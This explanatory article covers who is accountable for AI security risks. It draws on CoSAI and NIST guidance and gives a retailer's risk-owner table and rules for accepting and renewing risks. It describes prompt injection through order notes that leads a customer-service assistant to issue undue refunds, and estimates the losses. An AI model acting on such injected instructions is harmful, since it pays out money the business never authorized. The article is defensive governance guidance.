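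CoSAI divides accountability for a case in which prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its customers' systems from one another. The application's developer is accountable for input checks and for limits on the data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and for its own incident plan. The retailer is both developer and deployer, so it is accountable for most of the controls that could stop an undue refund.

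Customers will usually hold the retailer responsible in any case. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement fare policy. An agreement with the model supplier could help the retailer recover such a loss, but the retailer would still have to handle the complaint.

CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to laws and contracts. The retailer's contract should therefore require a fixed model version, notice before the supplier withdraws it, the results of injection tests, and a deadline for reporting incidents. The retailer also has to know which suppliers it depends on. In another survey, IBM (2026) found that 91 per cent of respondents did not fully understand their AI dependencies across vendors, models and infrastructure.

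US government guidance doesn't yet settle how to divide this responsibility. After its January 2026 workshop on the draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST wrote that there were still open questions about accountability for AI cybersecurity outcomes. Participants had described varied practices, including governance bodies drawn from several departments. An industry coalition likewise told NIST that the draft could specify governance better, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*.

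Other commenters asked for separate duties for developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from a 12 May meeting, propose four groups: AI developers, AI deployers, end users, and AI governance, which holds the management, fiduciary and legal authority. NIST was still asking participants how to spread accountability across the supply chain.

Two days later, more than 400 people attended a separate NIST workshop on AI incidents. NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

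The proposed groups can help a company check that it hasn't left anyone out, but they won't identify an owner. NIST lists software developers and end users as examples of deployers, so a programmer who builds the retailer's assistant and puts it into service belongs to two groups. For operating and monitoring a system, NIST's *Appendix A* names operators, designers, auditors, compliance experts and management, among others. That would include almost everyone who works on the retailer's assistant.

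### One accountable owner for each risk

The retailer's responsibility table covers five risks. Its last column gives the harm that may remain and the longest time the owner may accept it.

| Risk | Accountable owner | Operates the controls | Tests them | May remain, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-note injection | Head of customer service | Assistant and order-API developers | Application security, with an outside specialist | Occasional small undue refunds; 90 days |
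| Output rendering | Head of web development | Chat and support-desk developers | Application security | A script flaw awaiting repair; 14 days |
| Prompt changes | The assistant's product manager | Reviewing developer and platform engineering | Application security | A harmful edit that a reviewer misses; 90 days |
| Refund permissions | Finance director | Order-API developers | Internal audit | Repeated claims below the limits; 90 days |
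| Model upgrade | The assistant's product manager | Assistant developers | Application security, with an outside specialist | New kinds of attack; 90 days or until the next version |

The retailer's register gives a person's name beside each title, because a post can be vacant.

The head of customer service is accountable for order-note injection because that department decides what counts as evidence for a refund and bears the cost of undue refunds. The finance director sets how much the assistant may pay without approval, as finance already does for employees, so the manager who benefits most from quick refunds cannot raise the limit alone. If finance raises the limit from £100 to £200, a successful injection can cost twice as much, so the head of customer service has to reconsider the risk before the change goes live.

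Application security owns none of the five risks. If it did, it would answer for losses caused by rules it can't change and would also judge its own work. It can still block a release when a required test fails, and only the accountable owner's superior may overrule it. The privacy officer isn't in the table either, but the head of customer service must consult them about which order fields enter the context and how long the retailer keeps old notes.

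Encoding will fix the script flaw in the chat window, so the head of web development may accept the flaw only for as long as the repair takes. A busy schedule does not justify accepting it for longer, as if it could not be fixed.

The supplier makes the new version of the model, but the product manager decides when the assistant switches to it. The tests have to finish before the supplier withdraws the old version, or the retailer will have to choose between an untested model and no assistant. Delaying the switch is also a risk, because the new model may resist attacks better than the old one.

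### Who may accept what remains

No control will stop every hostile note, so somebody has to accept the remaining losses. The retailer lets a department head or product manager accept a risk if the expected yearly loss and the loss from the worst plausible incident are each £5,000 or less. The chief operating officer is accountable for larger risks. A risk that could threaten the business goes to the chief executive, who informs the board. No one may accept a breach of the law on the company's behalf, and a supplier's view that a risk is small doesn't count as acceptance.

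The order-note path shows why both amounts matter. With refunds limited to £100, the expected loss is £1,000 a year, well within the head of customer service's authority. But if someone found a wording that nearly always works, the retailer could lose £2,000 a day, the most the daily cap allows, and £6,000 over a three-day holiday weekend with nobody checking alerts. The head of customer service can then either have someone check the alerts every day, which limits the loss to about £2,000, or pass the decision to the chief operating officer.

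The decision record should describe the attack path, the expected and worst-case losses, the test results with the model and prompt versions used, and the date the risk acceptance expires.

A year is usually too long for a risk acceptance. In IBM's survey of technology chiefs, AI models had an average useful life of about 14 months. If every model lasted exactly that long and the owner accepted a risk at a random point in its life, a 12-month acceptance would outlast the model 86 per cent of the time (12 ÷ 14). A three-month acceptance would outlast it 21 per cent of the time. The average comes from large organisations, so the retailer's models may have longer or shorter lives. Ninety days also fits CoSAI's advice to review an agent's level of autonomy every quarter once it reaches L3.

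A risk acceptance should end early if a change, such as a new model version, calls for a full retest, or if a successful attack costs more than the owner expected. The owner then needs new test results before accepting the risk again.

If the owner does nothing by the end date, the refund tool switches off and staff handle all refunds until someone decides. This gives the owner a reason to act, but it could also encourage them to sign quickly every 90 days. The retailer therefore sends the fourth renewal, which would extend the acceptance beyond a year, to the chief operating officer with a list of the repairs the team has considered and rejected. An acceptance also ends when its owner leaves the post, because the successor has not agreed to it.
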